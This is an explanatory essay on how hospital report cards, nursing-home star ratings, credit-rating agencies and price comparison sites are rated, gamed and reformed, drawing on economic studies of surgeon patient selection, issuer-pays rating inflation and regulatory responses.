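The correction can only use what is in the records. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, point out that a database may show that a patient has diabetes but not how severe or complicated it is, which the surgeon can find out. Suppose a third hospital has average surgeons and the same mix of patients as Hospital B. Twelve of its patients die, so its adjusted rate is 3%. Half of its 100 high-risk patients have a 12% chance of dying and the other half a 4% chance, but they look identical in the database. If the surgeons turn away the 50 worst cases, only six patients die after surgery. The expected number of deaths is eight, because the formula gives every remaining high-risk patient an 8% chance of dying. The adjusted rate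 therefore drops to 6 ÷ 8 × 3% = 2.25%, even though the surgeons have not improved.

### New York publishes its surgeons' death rates

In December 1990 New York's Department of Health published death rates for coronary artery bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries. The department gave each hospital's raw, expected and risk-adjusted rates and its number of operations. *Start Spreading the News* (Dranove and Sfekas, 2008) lists the adjusted rates for 18 hospitals in and around New York City, which ranged from 2.09% at St. Luke's to 6.5% at North Shore.

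The department had the same figures for individual surgeons but did not publish them. *Newsday*, a Long Island newspaper, sued for them under the state's Freedom of Information Law. *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics* quotes an account in which health officials say they fought the lawsuit because most surgeons did too few operations a year for their death rates to be reliable. The officials lost, and *Newsday* printed the figures in December 1991.

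The officials had a point. If a surgeon does 50 operations a year on patients with an average 3% chance of dying, there is a 22% chance that nobody dies in a given year and a 6% chance that four or more do. A newspaper could therefore report a death rate of 0% for that surgeon one year and 8% the next, even if the surgeon's skill hadn't changed.

Doctors reacted angrily, but the department began releasing surgeons' rates itself in 1992. The figures also appeared on national television, in a *PrimeTime Live* segment called "Surgical Scorecards". One heart surgeon sued for defamation over the segment, according to Justice Green's opinion in the case.

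In December 1992 the *Buffalo News* reported that heart surgery deaths had fallen 36% across the state. *Cardiac surgery report cards*, a review of such schemes, concludes that it is unclear whether declines like this came from publication or from work inside the hospitals. To settle that, we need to know who reacted to the reports and what they did.

### Do patients switch hospitals?

*U.S. News & World Report* has ranked hospitals since 1990. *Reacting to Rankings* (Pope, 2008) matched the magazine's lists of the top 40 to 50 hospitals in each specialty to records of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. When a hospital moved up one place in a specialty, it treated about 0.9% more non-emergency Medicare patients in that specialty. When it moved up one place among the ranked hospitals in its own state, the increase was 6.8%. Hospitals moved by an average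 of five or six places a year, so the ranking changed a typical department's number of non-emergency patients by about 5% a year.

A new cancer wing might both raise a hospital's rank and attract patients, so Pope ran several checks to see whether the ranking itself had an effect. Emergency patients can rarely choose their hospital, and changes in rank had no significant effect on their numbers. The magazine's data were one to three years old when published, yet patients responded only after publication. The magazine also printed a detailed quality score beside each hospital's rank, and the rank still mattered after Pope controlled for that score. Patients therefore seem to respond less to a change in scores that leaves two hospitals in the same order than to a similar change that makes them swap places.

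The ranking gave patients very little information about their chances of survival. The magazine said that a survey of doctors, death rates and other hospital data each counted for a third of the score. When Pope analysed the scores for 2000, the survey explained more than 95% of the differences between hospitals' scores, and death rates explained less than 1%. This can happen when the parts of a score vary by different amounts. If two exams count equally but everyone gets between 50 and 52 on one and between 0 and 100 on the other, the second almost entirely determines the class ranking. Patients, or the doctors who referred them, were therefore reacting mainly to hospitals' reputations among the doctors surveyed.

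New York's reports did measure survival, but many studies found that patients ignored them. Dranove and Sfekas thought this might be because researchers hadn't considered what patients already believed. Suppose patients think a hospital deserves 80 out of 100, and they give their existing opinion three times as much weight as a new report. If the report gives the hospital 60, their opinion drops to

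0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75.

Patients should respond to the gap between a hospital's score and their prior opinion of it. If they already rated the hospital at 80 and the report gives it 80, nothing changes, even if every patient has read the report carefully.

Dranove and Sfekas estimated those opinions from which of the 18 hospitals bypass patients had chosen before the reports came out, allowing for travel time. They found almost no relationship between a hospital's popularity and its death rate (a correlation of 0.11), so the reports contained a lot of new information. In 1991, the gap between a hospital's score and patients' earlier opinion of it affected where patients went, though the score alone had no clear effect. All of the effect came from bad news. The two hospitals with the worst news lost about 64 patients between them, roughly 11% of their total, while hospitals that did better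 than expected gained no measurable number of patients.

Patients may also need journalists to draw their attention to poor results. Dranove and Sfekas cite an earlier study of death rates that the federal government published for hospitals nationwide. Higher-than-expected death rates had almost no effect on where patients went, but press reports of unexpected deaths had a substantial effect.

Patients' choices still put little financial pressure on hospitals compared with the lives at stake. Dranove and Sfekas consider a hospital with a poor reputation that does 500 bypass operations a year. If it earned an average score, it would attract about 70 more operations, worth perhaps $1.4 million in profit. If the better score reflected better surgery, about 14 fewer patients would die each year. Even at a conservative $1 million per life, patients would gain ten times as much as the hospital.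 A hospital that cared only about profit would therefore invest far too little in saving lives.

Patients don't depend entirely on published scores. Saghafian and Hopp, in *The Role of Quality Transparency in Healthcare*, cite research showing that better hospitals gradually gain market share, perhaps partly because patients and their doctors hear about results in other ways.

### What managers did in Wisconsin

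In the autumn of 2001 the Alliance, a group of Wisconsin employers that buys health care jointly, published *QualityCounts*, a report on 24 hospitals in and around Madison. It rated each hospital's deaths and complications as better than expected, as expected or worse, and listed the best hospitals first. The Alliance distributed the report as an insert in the local newspaper, and some employers mailed it to their workers' homes.

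Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, used the report in an experiment. They randomly divided the other general hospitals in the state into two groups, and sent one group confidential reports on their own results and the other group nothing. Nine months later they asked managers at all the hospitals what they were doing to improve. The same team checked the results after two years in Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*. Obstetrics, where hospitals' scores varied most, gave the clearest comparison:

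| | Public report | Confidential report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of improvement activities, out of seven | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Low scorers working to reduce bleeding after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers that still had low scores two years later | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds | Almost two-thirds |

Luck can't easily explain the pattern, because low scorers in all three groups should have improved a little by chance. Nor can measurement alone, because hospitals with confidential reports knew just as much about their own obstetric results and mostly did nothing about the bleeding. This is evidence against the idea that companies will act on bad figures once somebody makes them look.

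The test had flaws, though. The confidential reports contained less information about how other hospitals had done, so their managers may have lacked a basis for comparison as well as public scrutiny. The 24 hospitals in the public report weren't chosen at random, and they had dealt with the Alliance before. The two-year result also depends partly on the method of analysis. When Hibbard and colleagues adjusted for hospitals' size and how much their scores varied, hospitals with confidential reports improved as much as those in the public one. This was because one large hospital in the public report had a worse rating than before. When it was excluded, the public group was ahead again. The evidence that publicity increased effort is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved results.

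Managers in the public group expected the report to affect their hospital's image but not its market share, and they were right. An analysis of 2,234 hospital stays found no movement of patients towards the better hospitals. More than 85% of local doctors belonged to groups tied to a particular hospital, so most patients who wanted to switch would have had to change doctors too. Only 4% of people who had seen the report said soon afterwards that they had used it to choose or recommend a hospital. But many talked about it, and two years later people who had seen it were still better than other residents at naming the good and bad hospitals.

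A hospital has reasons to care about its scores even if it keeps all its patients. It has to recruit doctors and nurses, raise donations and answer to its board. Hospital executives have told Dranove that their boards pay considerable attention to poor scores. Managers in the Wisconsin study expected the Alliance to publish new scores in two years, and three-quarters of the low scorers thought they would do better next time. The Alliance didn't publish a second report, but by the time it was expected, the hospitals had already done much of the work to improve.

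Other employers had less success. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003), in *Employers' efforts to measure and improve hospital quality*, studied eleven communities where employers had created hospital report cards, and found that the effects varied greatly. Some schemes stalled in disputes with hospitals over how to measure quality, whether to publish the results and whether to tie financial incentives to them. The Wisconsin hospitals also disliked their report. Those with the lowest obstetric scores doubted its accuracy most, but many of them still tried to improve.

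### Surgeons' pride

Many doctors are competitive, and a bad score can hurt even if it has no other consequences for them. A doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, wrote on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog that when the federal website Hospital Compare launched, it became embarrassingly clear that the billion-dollar hospital was struggling to give patients a simple vaccine. The doctor tried to rouse colleagues by appealing to their competitiveness as well as their duty to patients.

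The economist Jonathan Kolstad tried to measure this motive in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (2013), using Pennsylvania's reports on heart surgeons. A surgeon who cared only about money would improve only as far as better results brought in more patients. Kolstad therefore estimated how strongly patients responded to quality, to work out how much each surgeon stood to gain. Surgeons already knew how many of their own patients had died, but the reports also showed them how their results compared with their colleagues' after risk adjustment. Kolstad found that surgeons responded four times as strongly to this new information as to profit.

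The exact ratio depends on how well Kolstad's model captures patients' choices. What he calls intrinsic motivation could also include other motives, such as fear of the head of department. Since Pennsylvania published its reports, his result doesn't show that surgeons would have reacted as strongly to a private letter, and in Wisconsin many managers who received one did little.

Still, comparison with peers can lead a hospital to act. Long Island Jewish Medical Center had the third-lowest bypass death rate of the 18 hospitals in New York's first report. *Journey to top performance* (2015) reports that in 2006 the hospital's leaders noticed that its death rate for heart valve patients was significantly above the state average, and launched an evaluation of the whole heart surgery programme. University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative*, a page about New York's data, also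 emphasises what hospitals and surgeons learn from their own results.

The audience that matters most for hospital rankings therefore seems to be the hospitals' own doctors, managers and board members. They react to a score because they have to work under it, although publication probably makes it harder for them to ignore. Patients rarely leave in large numbers, and when they do, they may be relying on a poor guide to quality.

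### Did patients do better?

New York's falling death rate covered only people who had the operation. If surgeons were turning away the sickest patients, the rate could fall while people with heart disease did worse overall. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier patients. Among cardiologists, who refer patients for surgery, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for the severely ill.

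Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by following everyone on Medicare who was hospitalised with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons' decisions about whom to operate on therefore couldn't affect which patients were studied. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which had both introduced mandatory reports on bypass surgery, with changes in other states. They judged how ill patients had been by how much hospital care each had needed in the year before the heart attack.

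After the reports began, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, though heart attack patients as a whole did not. Bypass operations became more common, but only among healthier patients, who gained little from them. Sicker patients fared considerably worse. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of around 9%, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about half a point. Hospital spending rose for both healthier and sicker patients.

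When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had surgery, as earlier researchers did, they also found that the death rate had fallen, by about one percentage point. The reports therefore seem to have succeeded when researchers study only people who had the operation, but to have failed when they study everyone who might have needed it.

The change also had a benefit, because teaching hospitals, which are probably better equipped for difficult cases, began to treat a larger share of the sickest patients. Some of the sorting may have been patients finding the right hospital, which is a major reason for having report cards (Healthcare Economist, *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores*, 2012).

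Other researchers have drawn a much more favourable conclusion from New York's experience. Eric Peterson and colleagues reported in 1998 that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. They also found that elderly heart attack patients in New York had become more likely to get a bypass, and that fewer New Yorkers were leaving the state for one. If surgeons had been refusing large numbers of patients, bypasses would probably have become less common and more patients would have gone elsewhere. But Dranove and colleagues found a shift towards healthier patients, which these averages could hide.

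Some of the evidence from Dranove and colleagues is weak. In their main comparison, the sickest patients' chance of getting a bypass hardly changed. It fell clearly only when they used neighbouring states as the comparison. The sickest patients did get fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens the artery with a balloon, but the report cards didn't cover angioplasty, so surgeons had no score to protect by avoiding it. They suggest that hospitals had become more cautious about all invasive treatment, which is possible but is a less direct explanation than avoiding a bad score. The evidence on deaths was also mixed, and the data stop within four years of the first report, too soon to show whether weak surgeons stopped doing bypasses or good ones got better.

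Surgeons fairly clearly selected their patients, but it is less clear that the reports did more harm than good. Dranove and colleagues don't conclude that report cards are harmful in general. They suggest scoring hospitals on everyone who arrives with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation. A hospital scored on all its heart attack patients can't improve its figures by refusing to operate on the sickest, because their deaths still count.

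### Nursing homes that counted their own staff

A score can also be wrong because the company supplies the numbers. The federal government has given American nursing homes one to five stars since 2008, based on inspections, staffing and measures of residents' health. For years, the staffing stars relied on a form that each home filled in itself, covering the two weeks before its annual inspection, and families had no practical way to check it.

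In April 2018 the government began calculating the staffing stars from daily payroll records instead. Jordan Rau of *Kaiser Health News* compared the old and new figures that summer and found that seven in ten homes had fewer staff than they had previously reported. The average drop was 12%.

Some of that was honest reporting. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019), in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*, found that homes tended to bring in more staff around the time of an inspection and let the numbers fall afterwards. A home that filled in the old form truthfully could therefore still mislead families about an ordinary weekend and, like a home that lied, earn stars for care its residents didn't usually get.

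Payroll records are harder to inflate because a home also uses them to pay people, and auditors can compare them with other accounts. Comparing records can also expose gaps in the health measures, some of which still depend on nursing homes' own reports. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020) used Medicare hospital bills to identify residents admitted with serious injuries from falls, and found that the homes had reported only 57.5% of those falls. Homes that left out more falls looked safer in their own figures than they were.

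### When a score can be trusted

A hospital score deserves more trust if it covers everyone with an illness, draws on records that others can check and includes enough cases to reduce the effect of chance. These features can conflict with the simplicity that makes patients and managers react to a ranking. A simple ranking can move a hospital up or down because of a trivial difference. *Newsday*'s list of surgeons was easier to understand than the state's tables of hospitals but less reliable.

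A single grade that combines many measures can also hide a serious weakness, because a hospital can make up for it with strengths elsewhere. The federal government's overall hospital stars average five groups of measures, including deaths, safety and patients' experience. Until recently, a hospital could be in the worst quarter of the country for safety and still receive five stars. Under a rule that the government finalised in November 2025, such a hospital can get no more than four stars in 2026, and from 2027 it loses a star. This makes the stars a better warning about infections and surgical errors. A small change in a hospital's safety score can also now lower its rating by a whole star, so hospitals near the cutoff have more reason both to improve and to game the measures.

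Raters also have to decide how to treat hospitals that won't answer their questions. In 2025 five Florida hospitals owned by Tenet sued the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that gives hospitals safety grades from A to F. They alleged that Leapfrog unfairly marked down hospitals that declined to fill in its survey. Leapfrog's approach has some logic, since Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies that people should think the worst of a hospital that stays silent. But a hospital may also refuse because it thinks the survey is a waste of time, so a patient who sees a low grade can't tell whether the hospital is dangerous or just uncooperative.

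## Does it matter who pays the rater? Credit ratings and comparison sites

The Florida hospitals that objected to their Leapfrog grades had to go to court. A company that dislikes its credit rating can apply pressure more easily, because it is usually the rating agency's customer. Investors can see most credit ratings for free, and shoppers can use most comparison websites for free, because the companies being rated or listed pay.

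### What a credit rating claims

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to default and how much its lenders would get back if it did. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade borrowers from AAA down to D, and Moody's uses a similar scale. Most grades have a plus and a minus version, and each step on the scale is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or higher count as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk".

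Nobody can check a single rating soon after it appears, because many bonds take ten or twenty years to mature. Even a default doesn't prove the rating wrong, since a BBB company that defaults may have been unlucky. Researchers therefore test many ratings together, by checking whether lower-rated companies default more often and pay higher interest.

Agencies start from a company's public accounts but also see things it hasn't published, such as forecasts and planned takeovers. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) notes that an agency considers this private information only if the company pays for the rating. In 2000 the SEC adopted Regulation FD, which stopped American companies from giving important news to favoured analysts before everyone else, but it exempted rating agencies. Share prices then reacted more strongly to rating changes, according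 to research cited in *The Real and Financial Effects of Credit Ratings* (Kisgen, 2012), as we would expect if the agencies now knew things that others didn't. Congress ended the exemption in 2010, though a company can still share secrets with an agency that agrees to keep them confidential.

### Companies borrow less to protect a rating

There is good evidence that companies change their behaviour to protect their ratings. In *Credit ratings and capital structure*, Kisgen (2006) found that companies close to an upgrade or downgrade issued less debt relative to shares than companies in the middle of a grade. The difference was about 1% of a company's assets a year, according to Gomes (2020) in *The Impact of Credit Ratings on the Decision-making Process behind Capital Structures*. Gomes repeated the test on data from 2001 to 2017 and found a smaller effect of about 0.3%, mainly from companies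 near a downgrade. *Do Firms Target Credit Ratings or Leverage Levels?* (Kisgen, 2009) had similarly found that companies cut their borrowing after a downgrade but didn't react to an upgrade.

A company near a downgrade might also borrow less because lenders have become wary of it. Kisgen's 2012 draft avoids this problem by using a change in Moody's methods. Moody's adds items such as pension shortfalls to a company's reported debt. In February 2006 it changed how it calculated some of these additions, so it counted less debt for many companies with pension shortfalls, although their finances hadn't changed. The companies that gained most from the new formula issued more debt the following year, equal to about 6% of their capital, and their assets grew by 9% more than those of companies that hadn't gained. In the wider sample, the companies that reacted most to Moody's adjustments were close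 to the line between investment grade and junk.

That line matters partly because the rules Partnoy described keep many investors out of junk bonds. Some loan contracts also let lenders demand early repayment after a downgrade, and Enron faced $3.9 billion of such demands. Kisgen cites an estimate he made with Philip Strahan that such rules add 0.39 percentage points to a company's interest rate for each notch its rating drops.

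These studies leave little doubt that a rating can influence a company. They don't show that the influence is good, because in 2007 companies were responding to a change in a formula. If companies will borrow and invest more because an agency has changed how it calculates ratings, it matters a great deal whether the agency has a reason to rate them generously.

### The switch from investors to issuers

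John Moody first sold his ratings to investors, and the ratings seem to have been useful to them. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that his 1909 ratings changed bond yields. Investors paid for ratings until Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970. S&P followed in 1974.

One explanation for why raters began charging issuers instead of investors is that photocopiers let investors copy ratings manuals cheaply for others, which made ratings as hard to sell as a campaign group's findings. Issuers had a reason to pay, since a good rating lowers the interest they have to offer. In 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the value of most bonds, with a minimum of $67,500. At the top rate, the fee for a $500 million bond would have been $212,500.

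Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. Once S&P began charging too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, worth about $51,000 a year in interest to the typical issuer. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

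Higher ratings could also be more accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same switch and found that issuer-paid ratings became better predictors of default relative to investor-paid ones. His explanation is that a company under contract to an agency will tell it more. Some of that private information will be good and will justify a higher rating.

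Better information and the commercial incentive may both have raised S&P's ratings. The ratings rose only where the incentive was strong, which better information doesn't easily explain unless the biggest customers also shared the most information. But the increase was small, and if the ratings also predicted defaults better, investors may have benefited overall. So the early years of issuer-pays are weak evidence that it ruins ratings.

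### How honest raters can produce inflated ratings

Rating shopping can make ratings too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bond deserves BBB, but two agencies make small errors, one proposing BBB− and the other BBB+. If the issuer pays only for a rating it agrees to publish, it will choose the BBB+, and investors will never see the BBB−.

The size of the bias follows from simple statistics. Suppose the two agencies make independent, normally distributed errors, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The kinder rating is always the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average of the two is right in the long run, so the bias is half the typical gap. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2, and the average size of a normally distributed quantity, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The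 published rating is therefore too high by an average of

½ × √2 × √(2/π) = 1/√π ≈ 0.56 standard deviations.

With three agencies to choose from, the bias rises to 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. Requiring two ratings only partly reduces it, because an issuer that consults three agencies can drop the lowest rating, and the two it publishes will still be too high by an average of 0.42.

Choosing the highest of three ratings inflates the rating more when the agencies' errors are larger. If agencies are typically wrong by a third of a notch about an ordinary company, choosing the highest adds less than a third of a notch. If they are typically wrong by three notches about a complicated security, it adds about two and a half.

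Skreta and Veldkamp used this reasoning in 2009 to explain why a payment system from the 1970s seemed to cause serious trouble only in the 2000s. They argued that securities had become more complex, so honest agencies disagreed more and issuers had more to gain by shopping around.

Investors could correct for shopping if they knew how many agencies an issuer had approached, but the issuer doesn't have to tell them. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, a 2010 draft of their 2012 article, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro assume that some investors see through inflated ratings while others take them at face value. For example, a pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on results may have little reason to investigate. In the paper's model, two competing agencies can leave the market worse off than one when enough investors are trusting.

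Suppose half of all securities are good and half bad, and an honest agency identifies each type correctly 80% of the time. With one agency, 80 of every 100 good securities and 20 of every 100 bad ones get a good rating, so a fifth of the well-rated securities are bad. With two agencies, a second opinion would help investors if they saw it, but the issuer decides whether they do, so a security needs only one favourable opinion. Now 96 of the good securities and 36 of the bad ones get a good rating, and 27% of the well-rated securities are bad.

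In the same model an agency may also inflate a rating deliberately. It compares the fee with the expected damage to its reputation, which is the chance that the security defaults multiplied by the future business it would then lose. For example, the fee might be $500,000 and the lost business $20 million. If a bad security has a 5% chance of defaulting soon, the expected cost of inflating its rating is $1 million, so the agency does better by being honest. In a boom that chance might drop to 2%, which lowers the expected cost to $400,000 and makes lying more profitable.

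### What happened to mortgage securities

The market for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) had the conditions for both kinds of inflation. A bank gathers loans or mortgage bonds into a pool and sells claims on it in layers, called tranches. Holders of the top tranche are paid first, so they lose money only after the tranches below them have been wiped out. In a $100 million pool, a $70 million top tranche is safe unless losses exceed $30 million. If the agency will grant AAA to $80 million instead, the bank can sell more of the pool at a high price, but the AAA investors lose money once losses exceed $20 million.

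Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the AAA tranches that one leading agency approved for 916 CDOs with those its main model implied. The agency often allowed a larger tranche than the model did. It made bigger adjustments when the model implied a smaller AAA tranche, and the usual explanations for such adjustments didn't account for them. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, one grade lower. Allowing for both the adjustments and the looser default standard, the average AAA tranche had only as much protection as the agency's standards required for BBB.

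The agency later downgraded the adjusted CDOs more severely than the others. If analysts had been adjusting the model because they knew something it left out, those CDOs should have held up at least as well. Honest judgement is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though the downgrades don't show whether individual analysts were giving in to customers or deceiving themselves. At least some analysts had doubts. Bolton and colleagues quote an analyst's email from April 2007 about a deal that "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

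Other researchers they cite found that securities from the largest issuers lost more value than those from small issuers, and that ratings were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom. A study summarised by the Review of Finance found that errors also varied by type of bond, with the agencies most generous to whichever type brought in the most revenue at the time.

Bad models caused some of the damage. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that the agency's data and assumptions had significantly underestimated what happened. A model that treats mortgage defaults in different cities as largely unrelated will fail badly when house prices fall everywhere. An agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake, but it would have had less reason to add a generous adjustment to the result.

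### Would more agencies help?

Before the crisis, many politicians and regulators thought competition would fix poor ratings. Fitch had long been much smaller than Moody's and S&P. A new management team rebuilt it from 1989, and between 1997 and 2007 its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth to about a third. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could test whether Moody's and S&P did better work where they faced more competition.

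Moody's and S&P's ratings got worse as Fitch's share grew, becoming higher and less closely related to bond yields. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share. Ordinary accounting ratios predicted defaults equally well in both, which suggests that the difference didn't arise because Fitch had grown in industries where defaults were hard to predict.

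Ratings shopping can't explain this result, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the US, whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency protects its reputation for the sake of future profits. If a competitor will take some of those profits, the reputation is worth less and the agency has more reason to please its current customers.

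The finding is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined Fitch's growth, controlling for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between its market share and the level of ratings. So it is unclear whether competition made corporate ratings worse, but neither study offers much evidence that it made them better.

This differs from what Hong and Kacperczyk found for stock analysts, whose forecasts became less biased when more of them covered a company. Becker and Milbourn point to two reasons. Analysts' income comes indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts, while rating agencies are paid by the borrowers they rate. Analysts' forecasts also prove right or wrong within months, while it may take ten years for a rating to be proved wrong.

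### Investors as paymasters

A new competitor may have a better effect if investors pay it. Egan-Jones, a small American agency that charged investors for its ratings, began covering companies that S&P already rated. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones started covering it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in default risk, and investors learned more from its rating changes.

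According to the CFA Institute's 2014 summary, the study covered 588 companies, and S&P seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones had given the lower rating. If S&P had just been borrowing a competitor's information, it should have raised ratings as readily as it cut them. More likely, it feared looking foolish if a company failed after a smaller agency had warned of trouble. Egan-Jones may have chosen to cover companies whose prospects were changing, which would exaggerate its influence, but Xia used several methods to check that the coverage itself caused the effect.

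*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* found that managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their companies, especially where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings. A rater can thus prompt companies to disclose more than the law requires, perhaps because managers see less point in hiding bad news that someone else is about to publish.

Yet investors who pay for ratings also have a stake in them. A fund that owns a bond loses money when an agency downgrades it, and one that has bet against the bond gains. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which a client's position biased participants' ratings of a company, though less so when the company had sophisticated investors who might notice. In a 2007 memo, quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating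 Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, the chief executive of Moody's complained that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", since issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades.

The most recent comparison found neither payment model consistently better. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch, which issuers also pay, was more lenient than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. But Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer sudden cuts of several notches.

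If S&P was accurate partly because Egan-Jones was watching it, though, a comparison of the two will understate what an investor-paid agency contributes. Such an agency may be more valuable as a check on its rivals than as a replacement for them. It is also unlikely to replace them. Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, uses a model to show that free-riding helps to stop investor-paid ratings from taking over the market, because investors who don't pay still benefit from the work of those who do. Egan-Jones later began accepting fees from issuers. In 2022 the SEC penalised the firm and its founder over conflicts of interest, after he had helped to decide a client's rating while also involved in winning its business.

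### The defence from reputation

Like other gatekeepers, rating agencies argue that no single fee is worth risking their reputation. In 2007 an equity analyst reported that S&P claimed to value its reputation more than revenue. Becker and Milbourn cite research on Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002 that found concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. Researchers at Penn State have since described their findings on corporate bonds as a "counterpunch" to studies that portrayed issuer-paid agencies as slow to downgrade and eager to please.

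The defence is fairly convincing for ordinary corporate bonds. Thousands of investors can read the same accounts as the agency, bond prices reflect their views daily, and no single company provides much of the agency's income. An agency that rated a weak borrower too highly would contradict a lot of visible evidence.

None of this held for mortgage securities. Outsiders couldn't see the data, a dozen banks arranged about 80% of the subprime mortgage deals in an SEC sample, and Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. Arthur Andersen had already shown that a firm can destroy its reputation for the sake of one client. The agencies survived the failure of their mortgage ratings, partly because many rules and contracts still required investors to use their ratings.

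### What regulators tried after 2008

In the summer of 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached a deal with the three main rating agencies. For three years, issuers of mortgage securities would have to pay for an agency's initial analysis whether or not they liked the result. Bolton and colleagues show that upfront fees remove the agency's reason to inflate a rating, but the issuer can still keep a bad rating unpublished. They would therefore also make agencies publish every rating that an issuer commissions. Even then, an agency that has already been paid has less reason to do careful work, so somebody would have to check its methods.

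The SEC tried instead to make unpaid second opinions possible. An agency can rate a corporate bond without the company's help because the accounts are public, but issuers of mortgage securities could block an unwanted rating by withholding the data. Under an amendment to rule 17g-5 that took effect in June 2010, an issuer that hires an agency to rate such a security must post everything it gives that agency on a password-protected website, where other registered agencies can use it to produce their own ratings.

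Unsolicited ratings of these securities were still rare in December 2012, when SEC staff reported to Congress on the problems of issuer-pays. The agencies more often published general criticism of deals that had gone to a competitor. The rule gave them access to the data but no incentive to use it. A full rating takes weeks of expensive work, nobody pays for an unsolicited one, and a harsh verdict annoys a bank that may be choosing an agency for its next deal. An agency that looked at the data on ten or more deals in a year also had to rate at least a tenth of them.

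Congress also tried to make the agencies legally liable for their ratings, as Coffee had proposed for gatekeepers. Courts had generally treated ratings as opinions protected by free speech, and the agencies were specially exempt from lawsuits over errors in bond sale documents. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 removed that exemption. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers print their ratings in those documents. SEC rules required the ratings to appear there for many securities backed by loans, so the refusal could have stopped sales of those securities. Within days the SEC told Ford's finance company that it could leave the ratings out, and later extended this permission indefinitely.

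The threat of lawsuits made rating agencies more cautious about ordinary companies, but perhaps not more accurate. An agency that fears being sued for optimistic ratings can protect itself by giving every company lower ratings. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings*, found that corporate ratings were lower after the law passed, agencies gave more false warnings, and investors learned less from downgrades.

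The boldest proposal would have stopped issuers from choosing their rater. In May 2010 the Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which an independent board would assign an agency to each new mortgage security. The issuer would still have paid, but it couldn't have shopped around or rewarded a lenient agency with more work. The final law replaced the board with a study. The SEC completed it and held a public discussion in 2013 but never set up the board, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. Of these reforms, it would have come closest to removing both causes of inflated ratings, though a board that assigned work without checking its quality might have kept poor agencies in business.

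### Comparison sites that live on commission

A price comparison site has much the same conflict of interest, because it earns a commission when a visitor buys insurance, a loan or an energy contract through it. Suppose 1,000 people visit a site and most buyers take the first policy listed. If the site puts a £180 policy first, 120 people buy it and the insurer pays the site £15 for each sale, or £1,800. If it puts a £200 policy first, only 100 people buy it, but the insurer pays £30 for each sale, or £3,000. The site earns £1,200 more by listing the £200 policy first, and each customer who buys it pays £20 more than they needed to.

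The site can also leave out sellers that pay no commission. That resembles rating shopping, since the visitor sees a favourable selection and doesn't know what is missing.

Shoppers have a big advantage over bond investors because they can open a second site and discover within minutes that the first one wasn't showing the cheapest policy. They can compare prices this way, but few people can judge in advance how an insurer will treat a claim.

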